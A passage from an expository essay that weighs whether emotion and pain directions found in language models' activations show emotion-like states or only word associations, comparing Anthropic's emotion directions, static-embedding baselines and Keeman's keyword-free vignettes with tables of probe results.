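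Primed concepts can also become part of the emotion a person reports, at least when the person is physically aroused. *Construct Accessibility and the Misattribution of Arousal* built on a 1962 experiment by Schachter and Singer, in which people who couldn't explain their own physical arousal looked to their surroundings for a way to label it. In the later study, researchers primed people with positive, negative or neutral concepts, had them exercise or sit still, and asked for emotion ratings either immediately or after a delay. People who had exercised and gave their ratings after the delay, when the exercise no longer offered an obvious explanation for their arousal, seemed to use the primed concepts to interpret what they felt.

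Moods also change priming itself. Storbeck and Clore made people feel positive or negative and then gave them priming tasks, including lexical decision. People in a positive mood showed the usual priming effects, as did people in their natural mood in a second experiment, but a negative mood inhibited the effects. If a sad mood weakens priming, then a sad person should show less of it than a person who was only primed with sad words, even on word pairs unrelated to emotion, such as BREAD and BUTTER. One could run the same test on a language model after the bereavement message. A drop in ordinary semantic priming would be hard to explain by the association of "heartbroken" with other sad words. The absence of a drop would be only weak evidence against an emotion-like state, because a model could have one that doesn't work as human moods do.

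### Which methods carry over to a model

Psychologists combined several methods to separate the effects of mood from those of word priming. Some of these methods work better than others with language models. The table lists the main methods.

| Method with people | What it separates | Counterpart in a text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental music | The mood from emotional vocabulary | Steering, which adds no words to the prompt |
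| Film clips | An emotional event from statements about one's own mood | A story without emotion words |
| Scrambled sentences | Emotional vocabulary from an emotional event | The same task, given to the model unchanged |
| Neutral statements with an instruction to feel sad | The experimenter's wishes from the content of the text | The same prompt, although the instruction itself contains an emotional word |
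| Words flashed too briefly to notice | Priming from guessing the purpose | None, because the model processes every token |
| A filler task before the measurement | A lasting mood from short-lived priming | Only a partial one, because the earlier words stay in the prompt |
| Neutral test material | A general change from easier access to related words | A later task on an unrelated subject |
| Facial muscle activity, heart rate | A bodily response from a verbal report | None that is independent of language |

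Music and film are both alternatives to the Velten statements, but only instrumental music avoids words. *Context effects in language comprehension* showed people clips from the cheerful *Happy Feet* and from *Sophie's Choice*, a drama about the Second World War, before giving them sentences to read. The experimenters collected mood ratings before the induction and again before and after each clip. Film characters talk, so a sad clip can also prime sad words. Even instrumental music could remind a listener of the word "sad", and psychologists can't prevent that by removing words from the induction.

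The scrambled sentence task is the easiest method to transfer to language models, and it puts emotional words into an unemotional situation less awkwardly than the record titles do. No one in the task has suffered a loss, and the user's request for help with a puzzle explains the odd word order. The items do still form sentences about emotions, such as "they seemed depressed". If these puzzles raised the sadness reading and shifted the coin-flip choice as much as the bereavement message does, that would be strong evidence for lexical priming.

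Hiding the words is a less reliable method, even in people. In the fourth experiment of *Affective Incoherence*, 132 students saw happy or sad words for 60 milliseconds each, immediately covered by a string of letters. When the experimenters later asked them to pick out the words from sets of three, they chose correctly on an average of 4.13 of 10 trials. Guessing would give about 3.3, so the words were not completely hidden.

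The filler task relies on the assumption that a lasting effect is more likely to be a mood than a fleeting association. *Toward a multiple method view of mood induction* found that a modified Velten procedure changed mood for up to 35 minutes, and that the differences in mood survived various intervening tasks. The experiment with Mozart and Barber shows that the assumption is unreliable, because the effect of the scrambled sentences outlasted the map drawing and the mood from the music may not have. The sentences may have acted earlier, while the students were reading about Paul, but a filler just before the memory test would not reveal that.

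Waiting doesn't help with a language model, because the word "heartbroken" remains in the prompt after a page of arithmetic and the model can still use it when computing the next token. Deleting the message removes the priming words, but it also removes every trace of the event, and any induced state with it. A closer counterpart to a delay in a human experiment would be to block later tokens from attending directly to the emotional words while leaving the intervening text in place. Any remaining effect would have to come through the intervening tokens. That would show that the model carries the information forward, but not whether the information is a mood or a summary of what the user said.

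Experiments on language models can easily use neutral test material. *How the Emotional Content of Discourse Affects Language Comprehension* had people read short positive, negative or neutral paragraphs followed by neutral sentences, some of which contained errors of meaning or grammar. People were worse at detecting both kinds of error after positive paragraphs than after the others. Priming by particular happy words doesn't readily explain this, because the test sentences had no emotional content to prime. The coin flip in the bereavement experiment is also neutral test material. A change in performance on unrelated material can still have causes other than emotion, such as distraction by an interesting paragraph.

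The largest difference between human and model experiments is that researchers can take bodily measurements from people. In *Embodiment of Emotional Concepts*, Niedenthal, Winkielman and colleagues (2009) recorded people's facial muscle activity while they judged emotional and neutral concepts. They argue that thinking about an emotion concept involves partly re-experiencing the emotion, but only when the task requires it. Muscle activity is nonverbal, so it provides a partial check on what people say. Experimenters can test for the same task dependence in a model by asking it either to count the letters in "heartbroken" or to comfort the person who wrote the word. Both prompts use the same emotional vocabulary, so the sadness reading at a late layer should differ between them if it tracks more than the word.

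Experimenters can also alter the body, though crudely. Centerbar and colleagues had students draw down the corners of their mouths and let their heads hang, without calling this a sad expression. The students reported feeling more depressed and angrier than students who held a smile, but no sadder. Steering is the nearest counterpart in a model, and it is far more precise. A model's activations are easier to read and alter than a human nervous system, but the activations and the emotion directions both come from text. An experimenter needs to know how much of a sadness reading word associations alone would produce before treating it as the equivalent of a pulse rate.

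## What word statistics alone can reproduce

One way to measure how much word associations contribute to an emotion reading is to build the same kind of direction from static word embeddings. These embeddings give each word the same vector in every context, so any result they can reproduce doesn't require an induced state.

### How Anthropic built its emotion directions

Sofroniew and colleagues took a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories of about a paragraph in which a character feels one of these emotions. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. Because the topics are the same for every emotion, topic alone can't explain a difference between the sad stories and the proud ones.

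The researchers instructed Claude never to use the emotion word or any direct synonym in the stories, and to convey the emotion through the situation and what the character does, says, thinks and physically feels. They read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to confirm that the intended emotion came through.

They then ran the stories through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They computed each emotion's direction, v_e, as the usual difference of means, subtracting the average across all the emotions from that emotion's average.

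The last step was meant to remove confounds. The researchers generated dialogues in which a person asks for information and an AI supplies it, with no emotional content and no pleasantries like "Great question!". They computed the principal components of the activations on these dialogues, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept enough of them to cover half the variance. They then subtracted from each emotion direction its overlap with those components u₁ to u_k:

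v_e (cleaned) = v_e − (u₁ · v_e) u₁ − … − (u_k · v_e) u_k

This reduced token-to-token fluctuation in the readings, although the main findings held without it. It probably does little against lexical priming, because the neutral dialogues contain no emotional vocabulary by design. Words associated with grief therefore hardly vary across the dialogues, and the components are unlikely to capture them.

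The finished "sad" direction raises the probability of "grief", "tears" and "lonely" as next tokens, and the finished "desperate" direction raises that of "urgent" and "bankrupt". These words seem to fit the emotions, but they are also words one would expect near "sad" and "desperate" in ordinary writing.

### What the ban leaves in the text

Because the word "desperate" is banned from the stories, the "desperate" direction can't simply be a detector for that word. Barenholtz objects that the stories still contain the words that usually appear with it. In his example, a published story for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest if he contacts a woman again. Another sample includes a bounced rent check, a phone that no longer works and a trip to the pawn shop.

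The ban also covers only words for the target emotion. The story about the man facing arrest contains "fear" and "hated himself", which are allowed because neither is a synonym of "desperate". In a third sample, a researcher spends the night "frantically documenting everything", which comes close to breaking the rule.

Asking a model to convey emotion through physical signs instead of emotion words produces stock phrases. Anthropic published five randomly chosen stories for each of twelve emotions. Two of the five "surprised" stories contain the phrase "jaw went slack", and two others describe an open mouth. In two of the five "nervous" stories the character wipes their palms on their jeans, and a character in one of the "desperate" stories does nearly the same. A program could sort a fair number of these stories correctly just by counting words like "jaw" and "palms".

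### Scoring a text with a table of words

A static embedding gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts, and these vectors encode a surprising amount about the world. Grand, Blank and colleagues point out that dolphins and alligators are alike in size but not in how dangerous they are, so a single similarity score can't capture both facts. They projected word vectors onto lines that represent features such as size, and the positions along those lines matched human judgements.

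Barenholtz looked up the vector for each word in a text and took the plain average, which discards word order. He then built emotion directions from these averages the same way Anthropic built them from activations. The method also ignores context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

It is easy to work out what such a direction can respond to. Averaging and taking a dot product are both linear, so for a text of n words with vectors w₁ to w_n,

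score = (w₁ · v + w₂ · v + … + w_n · v) / (n × |v|)

Each word contributes a fixed amount, and the text's score is the average of these contributions. The procedure therefore amounts to a sentiment lexicon whose ratings come from data instead of human raters. It is also close to a pure case of lexical priming, because a word counts the same whatever the text as a whole means.

The plain version of the bereavement message reads, "The hospital rang on Sunday. On Monday I chose the hymns and handed over Mum's blue dress." If "hospital" scores 0.9 on the sadness direction, "hymns" scores 0.8 and the other 15 words score 0, the message averages 1.7 / 17 = 0.1. That is higher than a message about a garage in which every word scores 0. Shuffling the 17 words into nonsense would leave the average at 0.1.

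### Twelve emotions in 709 stories

Anthropic did not release its stories, so Barenholtz used a set that an independent replication had generated with the same prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than Claude, wrote one story for each combination of 12 emotions and 100 topics. The replication discarded 493 of its 1,300 texts, almost all because they broke the rule against naming an emotion. That left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues.

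He held out a quarter of the topics, the same ones for every emotion, and built the directions from the remaining stories. He then tested the directions on the 188 stories about the held-out topics. A direction based only on incidental details of the sample, such as sad stories mentioning fences, would fail this test.

He scored the directions in two ways. The AUC measures how well each emotion's direction separates its own stories from those of the other eleven. The accuracy measures how often the correct direction gives a story the highest of the twelve scores. Uniform guessing would be right 8.3 percent of the time, and always choosing the most common emotion 11.2 percent.

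He built a second set of directions without stories, by taking the vector of each emotion word, such as "nervous", and subtracting the average vector of the other eleven. The table gives the results for the three embeddings he tested.

| Embedding | AUC, direction from stories | AUC, direction from the emotion word | Accuracy, from stories | Accuracy, from the emotion word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
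| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 31.4% |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8.3% | 8.3% |

A direction built only from the vector for "nervous" identifies the nervous stories reasonably well, even though the word appears in none of them. The stories must therefore contain many words with similar vectors. Directions built from stories do reliably better, so the stories add information that the emotion word's vector lacks, though a table of fixed vectors can still capture it.

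Model-written stories might be unusually easy to sort, since a model asked for twelve emotions may keep reusing the same gestures. Holding out topics doesn't prevent this, because a gesture such as a slack jaw fits any topic. A second test partly addresses the worry by using human writing from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people have labelled with 27 emotions. The embeddings separated the emotions with an average AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. Barenholtz then removed every comment, in training and in testing, that contained any of 244 words, made up of the 27 emotion words, their synonyms and related forms. This removed about a quarter of the comments but lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, to between 0.78 and 0.81, which suggests that the embeddings mostly use information other than the emotion words.

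Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared their 171 emotion directions and found that the main axis of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings. Another axis tracked arousal, at 0.66. They wrote that they did not find this particularly surprising, and that they expected a simple embeddings model to uncover similar structure in their stories, or even in the emotion words alone. They treated the geometry as a sanity check. Their larger claim, that each direction encodes the broad concept of an emotion, needs other evidence.

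Barenholtz reports no language model's score on the 709 stories, so it isn't clear how much better a language model's activations would do on them. Telling twelve emotions apart is also much easier than telling apart the 171 on Anthropic's list, which includes "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified". An embedding that distinguishes nervous stories from surprised ones could well fail to distinguish frightened ones from scared ones, and so might Claude.

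### The pain axis

Pain allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have run language models and embeddings on the same sentences. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short texts that each end in "I feel:". Half describe pain, whether physical ("The knife slices into my finger"), psychological, social, moral or cognitive. The other half are controls that share some property with pain, such as fear ("The footsteps behind me get closer") or a bodily sensation that doesn't hurt. They built the pain direction by comparing the pain texts with the controls, much as Anthropic built its emotion directions. They did this once with natural sentences and once with a rigid template in which only one or two key words change.

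The direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on held-out natural sentences and 0.85 to 0.94 on the templated sentences, depending on the model.

Independent reviewers tested whether simple word features could match the language models. Their best classifier scored 0.73 on the natural sentences and 0.67 on the templated ones, and they concluded that the separation was not lexical. Barenholtz then ran static embeddings on the same sentences and got 0.85 to 0.88 on the natural ones and 0.77 to 0.80 on the templated ones, which closes about half of the gap between the keywords and the language models. The reviewers' weak lexical baseline had made the models look further from word statistics than they were.

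The embeddings also reproduced how the pain direction's similarity to other directions depends on the choice of controls. Its low cosine similarity with those directions (1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated) was one argument that it encodes pain and not distress in general. The similarity was only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. But the recipe subtracts a set of controls that includes the fearful and angry sentences, which lowers these numbers. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured every direction against neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. With the GloVe embedding, they rose from 0.05 to 0.61 for fear and from 0.23 to 0.76 for negative emotion.

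Sentences about injuries that explicitly don't hurt also score well below the pain sentences, both in the language models and in averaged word vectors. A model therefore doesn't need to understand the statement that no pain is felt to produce this gap.

In the third version of the paper, from October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues tested embeddings themselves. Their results agreed with Barenholtz's on separation, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88 on the natural sentences, but the embeddings failed other tests. The first four rows below come from Barenholtz's comparison and the last three from theirs.

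| Test | Keywords | Static embeddings | 25 language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain against controls, natural sentences (AUC) | 0.73 | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Pain against controls, templated sentences (AUC) | 0.67 | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Pain against intense positive experiences (AUC) | not tested | 0.66 to 0.71 | separate in every model |
| Similarity of the pain and sadness directions (cosine) | not tested | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.38 |
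| Similarity of the natural and templated pain directions (cosine) | not tested | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Harm to the model minus suffering of the user | not tested | −0.44 to +0.30 | +1.03 |
| Change in score when the pain is someone else's | not tested | −0.39 to +0.45 | −0.91 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations. For the harm and suffering row, the researchers wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user mistreats the model, for instance by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work. In others, the user describes their own grief, illness or abuse. The language models' pain direction responded to the mistreatment but not to the user's suffering. The embeddings barely separated the two because both kinds of conversation use similar words. The last row compares pain sentences about "I" with the same kind of sentences about "he", "she" or "they". The language models' score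 dropped almost to zero for other people's pain, while two of the four embeddings scored other people's pain higher than the speaker's own.

Conversations about a user's physical pain, such as a migraine or a kidney stone, ranked low in both the language models and the embeddings. Of the 21 kinds of conversation, they came last in the language models, below casual chat, and between 16th and last in the embeddings. Tagliabue and colleagues concluded that the unusual vocabulary of these conversations doesn't by itself explain the low score. Still, because they also ranked low in the embeddings, this finding is weak evidence of anything beyond word statistics.

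An average of word vectors can't capture who is hurting whom, so the gap between mistreatment and the user's suffering is evidence against the simplest form of lexical priming. Two further controls help show how much of that gap has to do with harm. In the first, the researchers wrote the model 60 kind messages of praise, compassion or reassurance. These averaged −0.03, compared with +0.43 for mistreatment and −0.60 for the user's suffering. So 0.46 of the 1.03 gap depends on whether the user is cruel or kind. The other 0.57 is the difference between kind messages to the model and users' accounts of their own suffering, and part of it may reflect who the conversation is about.

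In the second control, users aimed the same abuse at themselves, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell by 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the type of abuse, which removed about half of its rise above the neutral conversations. A lexicon could respond only to the pronoun and the few other words that changed, so this is better evidence than the separation of pain from controls.

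The direction doesn't necessarily track something happening to the model. The pain score barely changed when the researchers gave the model different identities, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot. It also persisted when they swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke all the lines and they measured the score just before the user's reply. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that the direction could represent the state of whoever speaks next. Such a representation would help a model predict dialogue, since people who have just been insulted tend to reply differently from people who have just heard about a kidney stone.

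### How much a better score proves

Tagliabue and colleagues showed that averages of fixed word vectors cannot reproduce some properties, but their conclusion that statistical correlations between words alone cannot account for those properties is too strong. Language models learn from far more text and represent words in context, so they can pick up associations that fixed vectors cannot represent, such as the link between an insult addressed to someone and a hurt reply.

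Barenholtz therefore treats static embeddings as a baseline. If they reproduce a result, that result doesn't distinguish an emotion-like representation from ordinary word associations. If they don't, the language model has done something more than static embeddings can, though perhaps only by using richer associations.

He found that much of a language model's advantage over word vectors in predicting facts about places and people came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produce. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, reached an R² (the share of the variation that the probe predicts) of 0.88, while averaged word vectors reached only 0.50 to 0.59. He then tried embeddings with one vector per Wikipedia article instead of one per word, so that two places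 with the same name had separate vectors. On the places that had such a vector, R² was 0.79, against about 0.89 for Llama. For the year in which a historical figure died, the scores were 0.80 and 0.82, a difference too small to be reliable.

Similarly, a language model may outperform a word table on the bereavement message because it works out who or what "died". That would be evidence against lexical priming, but it would not show an induced emotional state.

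Barenholtz suggests reporting every decoding result next to the score static embeddings get on the same texts, and saying whether the model's advantage is a finer version of the same sorting or something different. For an emotion induction experiment, that means scoring every prompt with a sadness direction from static embeddings as well as reading the model's activations. If the two rank the prompts in nearly the same order, the activations add little beyond the static embeddings.

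Prompts from the crossed design are more useful than subtracting the static score from the activation reading, which leaves residual confounding just as adjusting for a lexicon score does. An embedding would very likely score the message about records called *Heartbroken* and *Can't Stop Crying* as sadder than the plain message about the hospital and the hymns. If the model's reading ranks them the other way round, such simple word statistics can't explain the ranking.

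The baseline can't test some of the evidence. Averaged vectors barely change when a single number does, so they offer no useful comparison for prompts in which only a dose of medicine varies. Barenholtz expects the best evidence about the models themselves to come from such graded prompts and from steering, which has no counterpart in a table of words. The baseline can't test the coin flip either, because an embedding doesn't make choices. His results bear on the activation reading and help explain how a wording score could rise along with it, but they don't explain why the model would prefer the sure 50 dollars.

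## Scenarios written without emotion words

Static embeddings estimate how much the words of a text can explain by themselves. Another approach is to remove the emotional words and check whether the model still responds to the emotion. Michael Keeman, a clinical psychologist, did this in *Whether, Not Which* (March 2026). He objects that earlier studies used texts that stated the emotion in phrases like "I was devastated".

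One of Keeman's vignettes describes a kitchen table laid for two, with one plate untouched and the coffee gone cold. A man's photograph and a small urn are opposite the woman's chair. Most readers will recognise grief at once, but a program that counts emotion words finds only "cold", which describes the coffee.

Keeman wrote 96 of these keyword-free scenarios, 12 for each of eight emotions: grief, rage, terror, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. His rules excluded emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of a character's inner state. The scenarios for each emotion cover three topics, which for grief are a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. He compared the scenarios with 96 neutral texts on the same topics and with 80 texts full of emotion words, which crowd workers had written for an earlier dataset.

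Keeman tested open models with 1, 8 and 9 billion parameters, each in a base version trained only to predict text and an instruct version trained further to follow instructions. Every prompt gave two worked examples, then asked the model to classify the emotion in a text. He trained probes at each layer on the activation at the colon after "Answer", the last token before the model's reply.

### Detecting emotion and naming it

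The probes separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts with an AUC of 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models. They reached these values between the third and sixth layers, at 9 to 38 percent of the model's depth. Probes also distinguished the eight emotions almost perfectly when the texts contained emotion words, but their AUC was 1 to 7 percent lower on the vignettes, and the drop was largest in the smallest model.

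The table gives the results for each model. The two transfer columns show how a probe performed when Keeman trained it on one kind of text and tested it on the other.

| Model | Detection reaches its ceiling | Eight emotions, with emotion words (AUC) | Eight emotions, vignettes (AUC) | Transfer from emotion words to vignettes | Transfer from vignettes to emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | layer 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
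| Llama 1B base | layer 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B instruct | layer 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 8B base | layer 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | layer 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B base | layer 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

Keeman compares the eight-emotion AUC scores with a chance level of 12.5 percent, which is the chance of guessing the right label out of eight. Chance for an AUC is 0.5, so the scores are still far above chance, but by a smaller margin than his comparison suggests.

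He concludes that the models do two separate things. They detect that a text is emotionally significant, which he calls affect reception, and this doesn't depend on emotion words. They also identify which emotion it is, which he calls emotion categorisation, and this partly depends on emotion words. He says the results falsify the hypothesis that emotion circuits in language models merely detect keywords.

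If "keyword" means a word that names an emotion, the probe doesn't depend on keywords, because a probe that needed words like "devastated" couldn't have scored 1.000 on texts without them. But the rules for writing the scenarios still allow words associated with emotions, as did the ban on emotion words in Anthropic's stories, and a word like "urn" can prime grief without naming it.

### Keyword-free and association-free

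A text is keyword-free if it contains no emotion words. It is association-free only if its other words are no more closely linked to the emotion than the words of the control text. Keeman checked whether his vignettes were keyword-free by matching each one against lists of about 20 to 25 terms for each of six emotions, plus about 35 positive and 35 negative words. Most vignettes contained no emotion words, but the lists would not catch an associated word such as "urn".

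His comparison also gave the language models an advantage. The probes were trained on labelled vignettes and could use any feature that separated them from the neutral texts, while the word lists had fixed entries. A fairer baseline would train a simple word-based classifier on the same texts, so it could also learn that "urn" goes with grief. Static embeddings would work well for this, and Barenholtz found that they could sort stories that never name the emotion. He did not test them on Keeman's vignettes, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. Keeman has released the texts, so anyone could run one.

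Any text about a death carries emotional associations, but an experimenter can give the control text the same ones. For example, a potter might set a table for two in a shop window, with one unglazed plate, an empty coffee cup, and a framed photograph and small urn with price tags. This scene shares most of its important nouns with Keeman's kitchen but contains no loss. If a probe trained on his vignettes scored the shop window as emotional, it would be responding to the objects, much as a model might respond to the record titles in the crossed design.

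### Detection in the first layers

Keeman treats early detection as a sign of a basic and robust ability, and compares it to the fast route by which the human brain flags a threat before identifying it. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that early layers mostly register the tone of nearby words, so early detection could reflect vocabulary instead.

The arithmetic of the first layer shows why. The activation at the colon starts as the colon's own vector, c, which is the same in every prompt. Attention, the step that mixes in information from earlier tokens, then adds a weighted sum of their vectors. Leaving out some details, the result is

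h = c + a₁Vw₁ + a₂Vw₂ + … + aₙVwₙ

where w₁ to wₙ are the starting vectors of the earlier tokens, V is a fixed matrix, and each a is the weight that attention gives to that token. A probe with direction v then gives the score

v · h = v · c + a₁(v · Vw₁) + a₂(v · Vw₂) + … + aₙ(v · Vwₙ)

In the first layer, each word adds a fixed amount multiplied by its weight. This is close to averaging static word vectors, except that the model can give "urn" more weight than "the". The rest of the layer transforms this sum but brings in no new words, so after one layer the representation at the colon is something like a weighted bag of words. By the third to sixth layer, the model has mixed the words several times and can represent phrases such as "one plate untouched". The ceiling performance in those layers therefore doesn't prove that the probe relies on single words, but vocabulary and short phrases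 remain a likely explanation.

Keeman also tested whether the probe had only learned to tell vivid writing from flat writing. The original neutral texts are rather plain, so he wrote 24 neutral stories with about the same length and sensory detail as the vignettes, on subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and canal locks. He ran them through the 1-billion-parameter Llama instruct model and scored them with a probe trained on the vignettes and the original neutral texts. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 1 (emotional), the stories averaged 0.04 at the tenth layer, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes. The highest-scoring story, a description of a salt flat, scored 0.34.

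This is good evidence that the probe isn't just detecting rich description. It does little to show whether the probe relies on word associations, because the stories avoid human stakes and relationships. Word vectors alone would probably also give a story about canal locks a lower sadness score than a story with an urn in it.

The scores at other layers are more informative. At the point Keeman labels layer 0, the detailed neutral stories averaged 0.32, and some scored above 0.5. He says the probe acts as a bag-of-words classifier there and is misled by words that also occur in emotional texts. The colon's own vector is the same in every story, so if he read the activation at the colon, this score must already include information the first layer gathered from the story's words. The neutral stories' average fell below 0.17 by layer 7 and to 0.04 by layer 10.

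Yet in the same model, the probe already separated the vignettes from their neutral partners perfectly by layer 4, where overlapping vocabulary was probably still raising the scores of neutral stories. An AUC of 1.000 on the vignettes therefore can't show that the model uses more than word associations. The later fall to 0.04 is better evidence that it does, since it suggests that the middle layers correct an earlier response based on vocabulary.

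The probes that classify the emotion have a different weakness. Keeman used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the texts and tests on the rest, repeating until every text has been tested. Each combination of emotion and topic has four vignettes, so when a grief vignette about a death is being tested, the training group usually contains others like it. The probe can then learn to identify grief from words associated with bereavement. Holding out whole topics, as Barenholtz did, would prevent this.

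Keeman checked whether vignettes about the same emotion were more alike than vignettes about different emotions, even when the topics differed. None of the 48 tests, one for each emotion in each model, remained significant after he corrected for the number of tests. The two strongest results were for grief. He estimated that the tests had only a 20 to 40 percent chance of detecting effects of the size he observed, so they provide little evidence either way.

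### Evidence that both kinds of text use the same representation

If a model represents grief in the same way whether or not a text names it, a probe trained on one kind of text should work on the other. Transfer scores were well above chance in both directions, but always higher when the probe was trained on the vignettes and tested on the texts with emotion words. Keeman infers that the vignettes produce a purer emotion signal, while a probe trained on emotion words relies partly on words that the vignettes lack.

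That is plausible, but associations would produce the same asymmetry. Someone who writes "I was devastated" usually also mentions what happened, such as a funeral or a divorce. A probe trained on vignettes learns to use such circumstances, which appear in both kinds of text, while a probe trained on texts with emotion words relies mostly on those words, which the vignettes leave out. The vignettes were also designed to cover several topics per emotion, unlike the crowd workers' texts, and a probe usually transfers better when its training set is varied.

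Keeman also used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Because patching intervenes in the model, it can provide causal evidence that a probe can't. He copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the vignettes, at the same colon. When both texts had the same emotion, the patch succeeded in at most 7 of 8 pairs (confidence interval 53 to 98 percent). When the emotions differed, it succeeded in all 17 pairs.

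He interprets this to mean that the patch carries a general signal of emotional importance, and that the model then works out the vignette's own emotion. But he counts a patch as successful if it shifts the model's answer towards the emotion of the text that supplied the activation. By that definition, copying from a rage text into a grief vignette shifted the answer towards rage every time, which would mean that the patch carried the specific emotion. His interpretation would fit if success meant naming the vignette's own emotion correctly, but that isn't the measure he describes. The model also predicts its answer at the colon, so an activation copied there at a late layer may simply carry the answer.

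The models' overall organisation is weaker evidence for a shared representation. Keeman computed silhouette scores, which measure how much closer items are to their own group than to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means tight, separate groups, and 0 means the groups overlap. In four of the six models, the texts grouped more strongly by type (with or without emotion words) than by emotion. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma instruct model, the score was 0.133 for type and 0.038 for emotion. The texts grouped slightly more strongly by emotion in the Llama 8B instruct model (0.091 against 0.066) and the Gemma base model (0.089 against 0.072). All of these scores are low, so neither grouping is strong. The crowd workers' texts also differ from the vignettes in author and style, which may account for much of the grouping by type.

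One result suggests that the vignettes require more processing than a word lookup. Keeman disabled the layers of each model one at a time. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama instruct model, disabling attention in the ninth layer cut accuracy by 52.5 percent on the texts with emotion words and 91.7 percent on the vignettes. Accuracy on the vignettes fell by more than 20 percent when attention was disabled in any one of 12 of the 16 layers, but only one layer had that large an effect on the texts with emotion words. This could mean that the model combines information across many layers to understand a vignette. It could also mean that the clues in the vignettes are weaker, so any damage is enough to change the answer to a wrong label. The difference between the two kinds of text almost disappeared in the larger models.

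### The two worked examples

The two worked examples at the start of each prompt both contained emotion words and were labeled "joy" and "sadness". Because the same examples came before every text, they can't by themselves explain why the model's activations differ between an emotional vignette and a neutral one. But they put emotional vocabulary into every prompt and primed the model to detect emotion. Keeman found that attention at the colon went mainly to the start of the prompt, punctuation and the two labels, in the same pattern whether or not the text contained emotion words.

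To test the examples' influence, he ran the 1-billion-parameter Llama instruct model without them. Detection stayed at 1.000, and the AUC for telling the eight emotions apart was 0.938 without the examples and 0.934 with them. This is reassuring for the probe results in this model, but he reports no such check for the other five models, or for patching and clustering. He also appears to have kept the request to classify an emotion when he removed the examples. The bereavement prompt contains no such request, so a model might represent grief less strongly when the user only wants advice about her mother's things.

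### A larger set of matched texts

A month later, *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) introduced a larger collection of 480 texts, made up of 192 keyword-free vignettes, 192 matched neutral texts, 48 vignettes of moderate intensity and 48 detailed neutral stories. The vignettes include the original ones and cover the same eight emotions across six topics, including financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance.

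The neutral texts match their emotional partners much more closely than in most earlier work. Each keeps its partner's characters, objects, setting, sentence structure and approximate length, and replaces whatever makes the situation emotional. In one rage vignette, a father has thrown papers across the floor. The papers show that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund in six withdrawals, each just small enough to avoid being reported. In the neutral version, the father has sorted the papers across a table, the fund has grown by four percent, and the brother has co-signed an account with six automatic deposits. The two texts are 82 and 81 words long.

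A probe can't separate this pair by topic, length or characters, but it can still use the words that changed, such as "thrown" and "withdrawal" in place of "sorted" and "deposits". Keeman rules out emotion words as the explanation for a difference between partners, but not other vocabulary. He acknowledges that in the loathing scenarios, a phrase such as "scheduling problem", said of a child, may be linked to disgust in the text that models learn from. Mentions of urns, emptied accounts and hospital corridors may likewise be linked to emotions in that text.

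Keeman ran three text-analysis tools on the collection. VADER is a list of words rated as positive or negative, with rules for combining the ratings. The NRC Emotion Lexicon assigns words to emotion categories. The third tool is a small neural network that others had trained on Reddit comments to sort text into seven classes. He compared the collection with 90 texts from the crowd workers' dataset, 80 of which contained emotion words.

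He reports the results as Mann–Whitney tests, whose statistic U counts how often an item from one group scores above an item from the other. Dividing U by the number of possible pairs, 192 × 192 = 36,864, gives the AUC. VADER's U of 11,500.5 gives an AUC of 0.31, so the neutral text scored as more positive in about 69 percent of pairs. The table shows the separation calculated from these figures and how well each tool identified the emotion.

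| Tool | Emotional against neutral texts (AUC) | Identifying the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.69 | Average tone pointed the wrong way for six of the eight emotions |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon, share of negative words | 0.61 | No difference between emotions in six of its eight categories |
| Neural classifier | 0.73 | 5.2% correct, against 82.5% on texts with emotion words |

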